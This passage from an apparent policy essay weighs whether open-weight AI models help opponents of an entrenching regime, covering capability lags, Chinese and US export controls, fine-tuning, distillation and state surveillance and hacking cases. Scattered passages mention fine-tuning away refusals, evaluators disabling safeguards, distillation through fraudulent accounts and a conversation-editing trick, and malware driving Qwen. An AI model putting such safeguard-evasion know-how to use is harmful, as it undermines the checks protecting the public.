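So far, Epoch's own index fits the lower rate better. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026, so at 14 points a year the leader should have reached about 166 in October. That month, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 and two other models had scored higher. The top score therefore rose slightly faster than 14 points a year, but the comparison is approximate because Epoch recalculates scores as it adds tests.

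### If the entrencher has unreleased models

The measured lags are between open models and closed models that the public can use. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An entrencher who controlled a laboratory would also have those private models. If the laboratory uses a model internally for H months before releasing it, a copy is L + H + t months behind the entrencher's model.

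Cloutier and colleagues give two examples of H. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They assume Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the company released Fable. Delays like these would put a two-year-old copy 32 to 35 months behind the entrencher instead of 28. OpenAI's loss data also include an unreleased model, and Don't Worry About the Vase points out a further gap between that model and GPT-6.2.

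Companies that compete for customers have a reason to keep H short, but an entrencher might never release its best model at all. Nobody outside could then measure the real lag. Open developers could not distil the model either, because they would have no access to its answers.

An entrencher would also face fewer restrictions than the laboratory's customers. To measure the models' full ability, AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards on the American models they compared with Kimi K3. The public versions refuse many requests for help with hacking, but whoever controls the developer can use the unrestricted versions.

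### Uses that need only a fixed level of ability

Defenders of the reserve can reply that many tasks do not require the best model. A copy that is good enough to translate a text remains good enough when the government buys a better model. In CAISI's formula, the task's difficulty δ stays the same, so the copy's chance of success does too.

The history of PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy") shows how valuable an old copy can be. Phil Zimmermann released this email encryption program in 1991, and people quickly spread it around the world. US export law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and the government investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case in 1996. By then it was far too late to recall the program. Somebody in Latvia had already made essentially the same argument that is now made for a reserve of open-weight models. In October 1993, as Boris Yeltsin was fighting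 the Russian parliament, this person wrote to Zimmermann that PGP had spread from the Baltic to the Far East and would help democrats if a dictatorship took over Russia.

PGP's users did not need computers as powerful as the state's. From version 2, the program encrypted each message with a 128-bit key, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A billion machines that each tried a trillion keys per second would need around 11 billion years to try them all. A thousand times as many machines would still need 11 million years. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the user's.

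Even PGP did not protect everyone equally well. The first version used a cipher of Zimmermann's own design that turned out to be weak. Later versions protected the message key with RSA, which relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. In 1999 researchers factored a 512-bit number, a size PGP had offered, though longer keys lasted longer. The FBI also got around the encryption that year by secretly recording a suspect's passphrase as he typed it.

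Open-weight models have no mathematical guarantee like PGP's, because an adversary can run a better model without the billions of years it would take to break PGP's encryption. The comparison with PGP works only for tasks in which the adversary's better model makes no difference. Such tasks are common, and include translating, drafting, summarising and most programming. Mozilla concluded in September 2026 that either an open or a closed model is good enough for tasks that take under eight hours. Much ordinary office work takes less time than that.

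For such tasks, premise 3 is largely right, and the reserve improves over time. Once somebody releases a model that translates well or writes reliable software, that ability stays available, and later releases can only add to it. A copy does become less useful as its training data ages, because a two-year-old model has no information about recent laws or new software versions unless its user provides the documents. This is a much smaller problem than falling 33 points behind in a contest.

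### Contests

In a contest, the adversary's ability sets the difficulty. If GPT-5.5 replaced the task in CAISI's formula, with a difficulty equal to its own ability, V4 Pro's odds of success would be about 1 to 12, or a 7% chance. Real conflicts don't follow such a simple formula, but it illustrates why a frozen copy falls behind even though it works as well as before.

Hacking is mostly a contest between attackers and defenders, so the danger from an old copy depends on how well its target is maintained. A two-year-old copy might find almost nothing in a system that a much better model has already searched and repaired, but it could remain dangerous for years to a neglected system, which hardly becomes more difficult to attack. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at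 roughly $1,000 each. These attacks depended on the delay in delivering updates and did not require superior ability. Kimi K3's one complete attack on the simulated network is similar evidence, since that network had no active defenders.

Defence is harder for an opposition with few people. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. An underground newspaper with one volunteer technician would have the same trouble against a state agency.

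Persuasion is harder to classify because it depends only partly on how a copy compares with the government's models. A model can write a clear leaflet whatever models the government has. But if the government uses better models to answer every leaflet within minutes, or to work out which argument will sway each reader, the result depends on how the two sides' models compare. An advantage in writing may matter less than an advantage in hacking, because readers also care whether they trust the author. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results, so the measured lags do not show how quickly a copy would lose influence.

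Weapons are more clearly a contest. For example, a drone's software has to cope with whatever the other side currently uses to jam, deceive or shoot it down. Factories and supplies also matter, and they usually favour the state.

### An opposition movement's tasks

Most of an opposition's routine work needs only a fixed level of ability, but much of its security depends on contests.

| Task | Kind | What decides the outcome |
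|---|---|---|
| Translating news and instructions | Fixed level | Whether the translation is accurate |
| Drafting letters, minutes and legal complaints | Fixed level | Whether the text is clear and correct |
| Searching leaked documents | Fixed level | Whether the model finds the relevant passages |
| Writing ordinary software | Fixed level | Whether the program works |
| Setting up encrypted messages | Fixed level | Sound encryption and correct use |
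| Organising supplies or a strike fund | Fixed level | Accurate records and sensible planning |
| Planning a protest the police do not expect | Mostly a contest | Whether the police can predict it |
| Winning over the public | Mixed | Clear writing, trust and the government's replies |
| Keeping phones and servers secure | Contest | Whether the regime finds a flaw first |
| Hiding from surveillance | Contest | Whether the regime's tools can identify people |
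| Breaking into the regime's computers | Contest, except against neglected systems | Whether the regime has repaired the flaws |
| Using or countering drones | Contest | Each side's current equipment and software |

The two kinds of task are connected. Sound encryption protects a message as it crosses the network, but it does not help if the regime has broken into the recipient's phone. A program can also do everything its users need and still contain a flaw that only a better model would find. An opposition that loses a contest could therefore also lose the privacy it needs for its fixed-level work.

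The holder of a copy can avoid some contests with newer models by keeping the computer that runs it permanently offline. A better hacking model is of little use against a machine it cannot reach, so a regime would have to find the computer, bribe someone or get malicious files onto a drive that people carry to it. An offline copy can still translate, draft and search documents, even when it is years old, but it cannot defend a public website or watch a network for intruders, because those jobs require a connection.

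## Whether new releases can be stopped and whether holders could improve old ones

According to premise 5, developers will keep releasing new open-weight models. If they stopped, an entrencher's opponents would have only ageing copies and would gradually lose their chances of winning in hacking and other contests.

### A small number of suppliers

Most of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 come from a handful of Chinese companies, chiefly Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Companies elsewhere also release large open models, including Nvidia, with its Nemotron family, and France's Mistral. If the Chinese companies stopped, new open models would still appear, but they would be weaker. In Raschka's comparison, the leading American open model's lag behind the best closed models was almost three times as long as the leading Chinese one's.

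Other governments are unlikely to fill the gap soon. An index described in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* covers 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty are language models, and the developers of 40 disclose how they build them. Of those 40, 19 start from an existing open-weight model, 17 from scratch and four do both, so more than half depend at least partly on somebody else's releases. The Centre for Future Generations warns in *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* that uncritical use of Chinese open models replaces one dependency with another.

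### Companies that change course

A company can quickly turn away from openness, as Meta did. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta could afford to give Llama away because it did not make its money by selling access to models. A few months earlier, he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop releasing models openly if their abilities made it irresponsible. After Llama 4's poor reception in 2025, Meta spent heavily on a new laboratory, and in April 2026 it launched a closed model, Muse Spark, saying it hoped to open later versions. Meta has since openly released a 30-billion-parameter model, which is useful but much smaller than the largest Llama.

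Alibaba sells closed models alongside its open ones. In November it withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, so customers can use that model, like Qwen3-Max before it, only through Alibaba's service. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites Chinese press reports of a dispute inside the company in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to release weights in full while management cared more about revenue from the service. The dispute may have contributed to the departure of the cloud division's technology chief.

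Z.ai, by contrast, moved from closed to open models. Its flagship was closed in 2024, but DeepSeek's success with R1 convinced its leaders that an open model could make the company famous and still bring in paying customers. Li Zixuan, one of its directors, also said that American customers do not trust a Chinese company's online service: "people just don't accept your API" (the connection through which other programs send requests to a model). Z.ai still keeps some models closed.

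These reasons for openness apply mostly to companies that lack customers, trust or chips. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Chinese start-ups have too few chips to serve many users while also training their next models, so they lose less business by letting others run their weights than OpenAI would. ByteDance's Doubao, one of the most widely used models in China, is closed. A challenger that succeeds may therefore lose its reasons to be open, though a new challenger may then release open models in its place.

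Even companies that release weights often sell the model first. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and uploaded the weights on 27 July. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released the weights two weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). During the delay, the company is the only seller of the model, and its government can still stop the release of the weights with a single order.

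### Beijing's draft controls

In the summer of 2026, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to consider limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both closed and open, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The limits might cover only future models, according to the Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), which carried the report. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as an offence under the national security law and restricting who may fund AI start-ups.

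At a meeting convened in May by a branch of China's Supreme People's Court, the legal scholar Chen Bing of Nankai University had already proposed a three-tier system for deciding which models to release. Developers of basic open technology would only have to file a notice. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology central to national security would generally stay closed.

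On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would go partway in this direction by adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology behind models trained on the most sensitive national data and behind agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. It would also ban exports of software that uses AI to generate malicious code. It would restrict exports of some chip designs and voice recognition methods, and of software that finds security flaws.

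The draft treats the same model differently depending on how it reaches foreign users. The table is based on the commerce ministry's published answers to journalists and, for the first row, on the account in Global Times.

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Exports a model trained on "core data" | Banned |
| Publishes restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic licence, granted almost at once |
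| Installs a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad | Subject to export control |
| Installs it on the company's own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Offers it through an API, app or website | Not an export of the model |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

A large model would count as restricted if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, it had more than 2 trillion parameters, or it ranked among the world's ten most capable. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) attributes these thresholds to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. Models trained on "important data" would be restricted whatever their size.

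The limit on size would catch Kimi K3, with its 2.8 trillion parameters, but the limit on training probably would not. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per word fragment × word fragments in the training data

K3 uses about 104 billion weights to process each token (a fragment of text), so training it would take 10²⁶ operations only if the training data reached about 160 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion. The third criterion matters most for a reserve because it would cover any open model ranked in the world's top ten, whatever its size or cost.

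The exemption for public technology protects the copies already in circulation, and the automatic licences let new releases continue for now. But a government can slow an automatic procedure without passing a new law. China began requiring licences for several rare-earth metals and magnets in April 2025, and its magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. "Core data" is also a flexible term, which Chinese law applies to data concerning national security, the main arteries of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods and major public interests. A ministry that wanted to block a model could probably find such data among the trillions of word fragments used to train it.

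### What has happened since the draft

Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, although the catalogue is not yet final. They must judge for themselves whether the requirement applies, and it includes exports that were already under way. Within a week, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some it has yet to release, according to *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. An analyst quoted in the report thought a clear procedure would reassure foreign customers.

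The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December. Releases have continued in the meantime. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, almost three weeks after registration began, and Alibaba released a small Qwen4 model in December. Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear it can stop the outflow but is not doing so, and this still seems right.

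China's leaders have also publicly supported openness. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster notes that the wording goes back to a 2017 plan, before modern language models existed, and that Xi's next point was the need for security and control. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, predicts that the two priorities will become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier.

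DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Cheung and Wang explain that Beijing gains from open release because it lets programmers elsewhere improve Chinese models, lets Chinese chip makers adapt their products to them, spreads Chinese technical standards, and gives Chinese ministries, banks and the army models they can run offline. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models was fairly safe because few people could run them on a threatening scale, and the United States, which could, already had better ones.

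Most of these advantages depend on China being behind. A government with the world's best model would gain much less from giving it away and have more to fear from others using it. Webster thinks hacking is more likely than political dissent to trigger a clampdown. Open models may already be nearly good enough at hacking to worry officials. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 completed a full attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview.

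### American controls on new releases

US policymakers have debated whether to let American companies publish the weights of their most advanced models. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that restricting these releases would not slow China and would push foreign users towards Chinese models, which accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year. This is a good argument about commercial influence, but a government that feared its own citizens would probably give it little weight.

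The United States has no established legal tool for controlling published weights, according to Cheung and Wang. The January 2025 export rule exempted them, and the government rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect. Still, the June order against Fable and Mythos shows how fast officials can act against a single company. A developer that has announced a release but not yet uploaded the files is just as easy to find as Anthropic was. It could challenge an order in court, but the model would lose much of its value during a delay of several months.

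American controls on computing power can also slow Chinese releases. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, even if the data centres are in third countries. Exporters now also generally need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says the rule closes a way around existing limits on shipping chips to China. If Chinese developers cannot replace the machines they rent abroad, their models will probably appear later or fall further behind.

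### Fine-tuning a frozen copy

If releases stopped, holders could still improve the copies they had. Fine-tuning is the cheapest way to do this. Full training of a large model usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the computer must store the weights, the corrections to them and running averages of past corrections. For Kimi K3, that is about 45 terabytes, or the combined memory of about 560 H100 accelerators.

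Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. A square table of weights with 4,096 rows and columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two thin tables, one with 16 columns and the other with 16 rows, which together contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. *QLoRA* (Dettmers et al., 2023) combined LoRA with 4-bit compression to fine-tune a 65-billion-weight model on a single accelerator with 48 GB of memory.

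An opposition could fine-tune a copy to learn a regional language, the movement's own procedures or the form of a new legal complaint. It could also remove refusals that get in the way. Making the model more capable in general would be much harder, because a few thousand examples mostly teach a model to use abilities it already has. In *s1*, for example, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the resulting model rivalled an early OpenAI reasoning model in competition mathematics. But the worked reasoning came from Google's Gemini, a stronger closed model.

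### Distillation and the need for a teacher

DeepSeek's smaller R1 models show how much a weak model can gain from a stronger one. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 example answers, most of them written by R1. About 600,000 contained step-by-step reasoning, and DeepSeek discarded wrong or unreadable attempts. The rest covered tasks such as answering factual questions and writing. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six existing Qwen and Llama models on the whole collection. It tested them on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, and on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond.

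| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, 671 billion weights | The teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Llama, 70 billion | R1's answers | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | R1's answers | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | R1's answers | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Llama, 8 billion | R1's answers | 50.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | R1's answers | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | R1's answers | 28.9% | 33.8% |
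| Qwen, 32 billion | Its own trial and error | 47.0% | 55.0% |

The last row matters most for people cut off from new models. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding it for correct answers over more than 10,000 rounds. It reached 47% on AIME, while the version distilled from R1, meaning trained on R1's answers, reached 72.6% with much less computing. None of the six distilled models matched R1 on either test. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond current limits may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

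Holders of a large model could use its answers to train good small models that run on laptops. If 800,000 answers averaged 5,000 word fragments each, a server writing 1,000 fragments a second in total would need about 46 days to produce them. This would spread the large model's existing abilities to more people, but it would not make the best model in the reserve any better.

To raise that level, they would need answers from a better model, and its owner can make these hard to get. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Zhou describes further safeguards that Anthropic introduced in October. One stops users from altering the earlier part of a conversation, a trick that can expose the model's reasoning. Zhou found no comprehensive federal policy on distillation at that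 time, so most of the protection came from the companies.

Such safeguards slow distillation but don't end it, because every useful answer to a paying customer can also serve as a training example. It would be simpler for an entrencher to let only trusted people use the best model.

Copying a stronger model's answers has limits even when those answers are available. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's outputs. Human raters liked the results, but more careful tests showed that the models had learned ChatGPT's style and gained little on tasks that the examples did not cover. Fine-tuning Qwen models on R1's much richer examples worked better, perhaps because the examples showed the reasoning and the Qwen models were already good at mathematics.

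### Spending more computation on each answer

Holders can also get more out of unchanged weights by letting the model think for longer or answer more than once. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental relative of R1, solved 71.0% of the AIME problems with one answer each. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, the score rose to 86.7%.

Repeated attempts help most when a program can recognise a correct answer. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 250 independent attempts. Real attempts are less independent, since some problems are beyond the model. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues (2024) gave an open DeepSeek model real programming faults to repair. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250, leaving 44% unsolved. The best single-attempt result at the time was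 43%.

Generating many attempts and keeping one that works makes an old copy considerably better at repairing software or searching for flaws, where tests can confirm success. It helps less with planning a protest, because nobody can try 250 plans and keep the one that worked. It also multiplies the computing power needed, and an opposition has little of it. The entrencher can use the same method with a better model and far more machines. A model released in 2026 already reasons at length, so its holders could not repeat the large jump that reasoning brought in 2024 and 2025.

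### Training a new model over the internet

In principle, holders with machines in many places could train a new model together. Ordinary training combines the corrections from all the chips after every step, which requires very fast connections inside one building. In methods for training over the internet, each site takes many steps alone, often a hundred or more, before the sites average their changes.

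The sites must still exchange a lot of data. At 16 bits per weight, a 72-billion-weight model takes up 144 GB, and sending a full set of changes at 100 megabits per second would take more than three hours. If the sites round the changes and send only the largest ones, they can cut the data about a hundredfold and the sending time to roughly two minutes.

The American start-up Prime Intellect completed an early run of this kind, INTELLECT-1, in November 2024. It trained a 10-billion-weight model on a trillion word fragments with up to 112 H100s on three continents. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-weight model completed in early 2026, is one of the largest such runs so far. The table compares these two runs with ordinary training runs. The figures are calculated with the formula above, except for Grok 4's, which is Epoch AI's estimate.

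| Model | Where the training took place | Training operations |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 5 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek V3 | Data centre | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Data centre | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Data centre | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Training Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much computation as training Covenant-72B, and the largest runs of 2026 probably took even more. Epoch AI calculated in late 2025 that the computation used for training over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued, a thousandfold gap would close in about five years. But the faster growth started from a very small base, and sustaining it would require far more chips than volunteers have contributed so far.

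Improving an existing model this way is cheaper than training a new one from scratch, but the gains have been small. Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2, released in May 2025, by continuing the reinforcement learning of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, on machines connected over the internet. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, while its score for following instructions fell slightly.

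These projects also had advantages that a resistance movement would lack. They recruited openly, and participants often contributed whole servers of data-centre chips. Machines training a model together exchange large amounts of data for weeks, so a regime that monitors the network could find many of them. The regime could also join under a false name and send harmful changes, which the organisers would have to detect. Exiles in a free country could avoid most of the surveillance, but they would still need the chips. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which would take almost three years on 112 H100s, the number INTELLECT-1 used at its peak.

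Better methods could reduce this time, and a capable copy might help find them. Holders could then train a model as good as V3 with far fewer chips than DeepSeek used. But an entrencher who learned of the same methods could apply them to thousands of times as much computing power. The methods would therefore help the opposition more with tasks that require a fixed level of capability than with contests against the entrencher.

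## Whether rulers or their opponents gain more from open models

Premise 4 is that released models help an entrencher's opponents at least as much as the entrencher. Rulers can download the same files as everyone else, and they usually have far more computers to run them on. Much of the public evidence about state use comes from China, where the army publishes many of its purchasing requests.

### Military use in China

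In June 2024 six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military use that they had built on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and fine-tuned on 100,000 military dialogues. Two of their three institutions belonged to the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, according to *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report carried by Dawn. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* notes that their paper did not specify the exact applications.

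Joelle Pineau, then a head of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 dialogues were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of word fragments used in a model's original training. The comparison is a little unfair, since fine-tuning always needs far less data. But a research paper about a small chatbot is hardly evidence that the army gained anything from Llama. It mainly shows that military researchers were interested and that the licence did not stop them.

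By 2025 much of this interest had moved to Chinese models. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) draws on thousands of PLA purchasing documents. Two US House committees examined similar records for a November 2026 report, which IANS summarised in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The table lists some of the requests.

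| Date | Models | What the military wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM | A model to adapt on a military office network |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A training ground for hacking, with "intelligent attack" |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | Research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures, with sixteen H100 chips |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, and analysis of flight paths and images |
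| January 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Servers for a command information system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Development of software and agents on a network without internet access |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions |

A purchasing request is good evidence that a unit wanted a product, but not that it received one. The committees found no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek, and Reuters could not establish whether suppliers had built all the products in the documents it reviewed. The requests are also a tiny part of military buying. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens that named DeepSeek over six months, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day.

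Claims about performance are weaker still. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the speed doesn't show that the assessments were good. The Jamestown Foundation cites warnings from sceptical military authors that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes assigns targets too aggressively and that R1 is too large for small drones. The same discussion describes V3 as the more compact of the two, although both have 671 billion weights, so some of this literature may rest on little practical experience.

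The May 2026 request is the most relevant to a reserve because it required all four model families to work entirely on an internal network. The army wanted what an opposition movement would also want from open weights, a capable model that no outside company can observe or switch off.

### Police and surveillance

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (February 2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose users were promoting a surveillance tool. The tool was supposed to read posts on platforms such as X, Facebook and Telegram, find calls to join protests about human rights in China, and pass the results to the Chinese authorities. One user had ChatGPT correct the tool's code, which most often named the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as the model that would analyse the posts. OpenAI could not verify the sales pitches or determine whether anyone had deployed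 the tool.

The choice of model is still informative, because an 8-billion-parameter model runs on a laptop. Like translating a leaflet, deciding whether a post announces a demonstration requires only a fixed level of ability, so old and small copies can remain useful to a surveillance agency for years.

Chinese police adopted DeepSeek quickly. On 27 February 2025, about five weeks after the release of R1, a police station in Nanchang announced that it had used DeepSeek to look up laws during a family's housing dispute. Police in Chengdu connected the model to their data centres, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek*. By October, police elsewhere were testing it to combine case files and analyse video, but most of these projects were pilots, and officers mostly used DeepSeek to draft documents.

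In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* described a much larger operation. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked for help polishing progress reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the government. The reports described 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, and thousands of fake accounts. The teams used AI, mostly open-weight models on their own machines, for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. According to one report, they had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

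OpenAI could not confirm which models the teams had used, but its investigators matched several of the user's other claims to real posts, including a rare hashtag and a fake obituary for a living dissident. The account is therefore fairly credible as a description of the operation, but less credible as evidence that open models contributed much to it.

The online posts seem to have achieved little. The user reported more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (about 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. The more frightening tactics relied on people. According to the user, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, and officials arrested and interrogated a woman suspected of a pro-Taiwan tweet. Some dissidents reportedly posted less or gave up. The models may have helped to choose targets and write messages, but an opposition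 group with the same models would not have had officers to carry out these tactics.

The user also asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user returned with a progress report that suggested the campaign had gone ahead. It is unknown whether an open model had replaced ChatGPT, and experienced propagandists could have planned it without one.

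Closed models give outsiders a chance to notice and interrupt such work. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic disrupted a suspected Chinese intelligence operation that had been using Claude since December 2025. No company could have disrupted a police unit running Qwen on its own computers in this way.

### Governments without a leading laboratory

Russian hackers appear to have used an open-weight model in at least one attack. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, analysed LAMEHUG, malicious software emailed to Ukrainian officials. Once installed, it sent written instructions to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model through Hugging Face's online service. The model returned Windows commands for listing the computer's details and copying documents, which the software then ran. CERT-UA attributed the attack with moderate confidence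 to APT28, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence.

The evidence that the attack used Qwen is strong because investigators had the program itself. Qwen probably helped the attackers little, since a competent programmer could write the same commands in minutes. The attackers also chose to rely on the servers of an American company, which could have blocked their accounts. More serious attackers would run the model privately.

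Companies in countries without a leading laboratory can adapt open weights. The Russian bank T-Bank built its T-Pro model on Qwen2.5, and the Iranian company Part built a Persian model called Dorna on Llama 3. These are commercial projects and don't show what the two countries' security services are doing, but they suggest that those services would have the skills to do the same. A sanctioned government that cannot buy access to the best closed models could have a good model in its own language within months.

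### Use by a regime's opponents

Journalists and activists have good reasons to run models on their own machines. Whisper, a speech recognition model whose weights OpenAI published in 2022, lets a reporter transcribe a confidential interview without uploading it. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which published the Panama Papers, offers Datashare, a program that runs on a reporter's own computer. It searches leaked files and uses open language-processing software to pick out the names of people, organisations and places. These tools do limited jobs well, and a source's safety may depend on keeping the files on the reporter's computer.

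During the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, the police and their opponents had similar technology, but the police were freer to use it. Colin Cheung built a tool that identified police officers by comparing pictures of them with a collection of photographs, and he posted a video of it on Facebook. Police arrested him, he believed because of the tool. The police could use face recognition on protesters without risking arrest.

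Opponents also have to obtain their copies in time. When Nepal's government blocked social media in September 2025, people there downloaded Bitchat, a messaging program that can work without the internet, tens of thousands of times. A small language model could spread the same way, but only while people still had some internet access. After a complete shutdown, they would have to pass it on by hand.

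The number of known cases is a poor measure of which side benefits more. An army that buys a DeepSeek server leaves a tender, a contract and sometimes an article in a police journal. A dissident group that uses Qwen to check its software has strong reasons to keep that secret. Governments also hide their most sensitive projects, but they have more routine uses that they are willing to publicise.

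Criminal hacking also suggests what an actor without a state's resources might do. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The cited passage does not establish who the attacker was or how many people were involved, so this may not have been the work of a small group. If it was, open weights can help the weaker side do serious damage to large organisations. An opposition could use the same ability against a ministry, though criminals could also use it against the opposition.

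### One model and a thousand times as many copies

Suppose an opposition movement runs 10 copies of a model and a regime runs 10,000 copies of the same model. How much the difference matters depends on the work the copies are doing.

Having fewer copies than the regime may not matter for translation. If the movement needs 200 pages translated a day and its 10 copies can do that, another 9,990 would add nothing. The first copies may also help the movement more than the regime, which already employs translators, lawyers and programmers, while a group of twenty volunteers may have none. This is the best argument for premise 4, and it applies to most of the routine work an opposition does.

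Searching for flaws in software is different, because it matters who finds each flaw first. Assume that every copy searches equally fast and that the regime repairs a flaw as soon as it finds one. The opposition's chance of finding a given flaw in the regime's software first is then

10 ÷ (10 + 10,000) = 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

But the regime has to find every flaw first, because the opposition needs only one. If there are *n* independent flaws, the opposition's chance of finding at least one first is 1 − (1,000/1,001)ⁿ.

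| Flaws in the regime's software | Chance that the opposition finds at least one first |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

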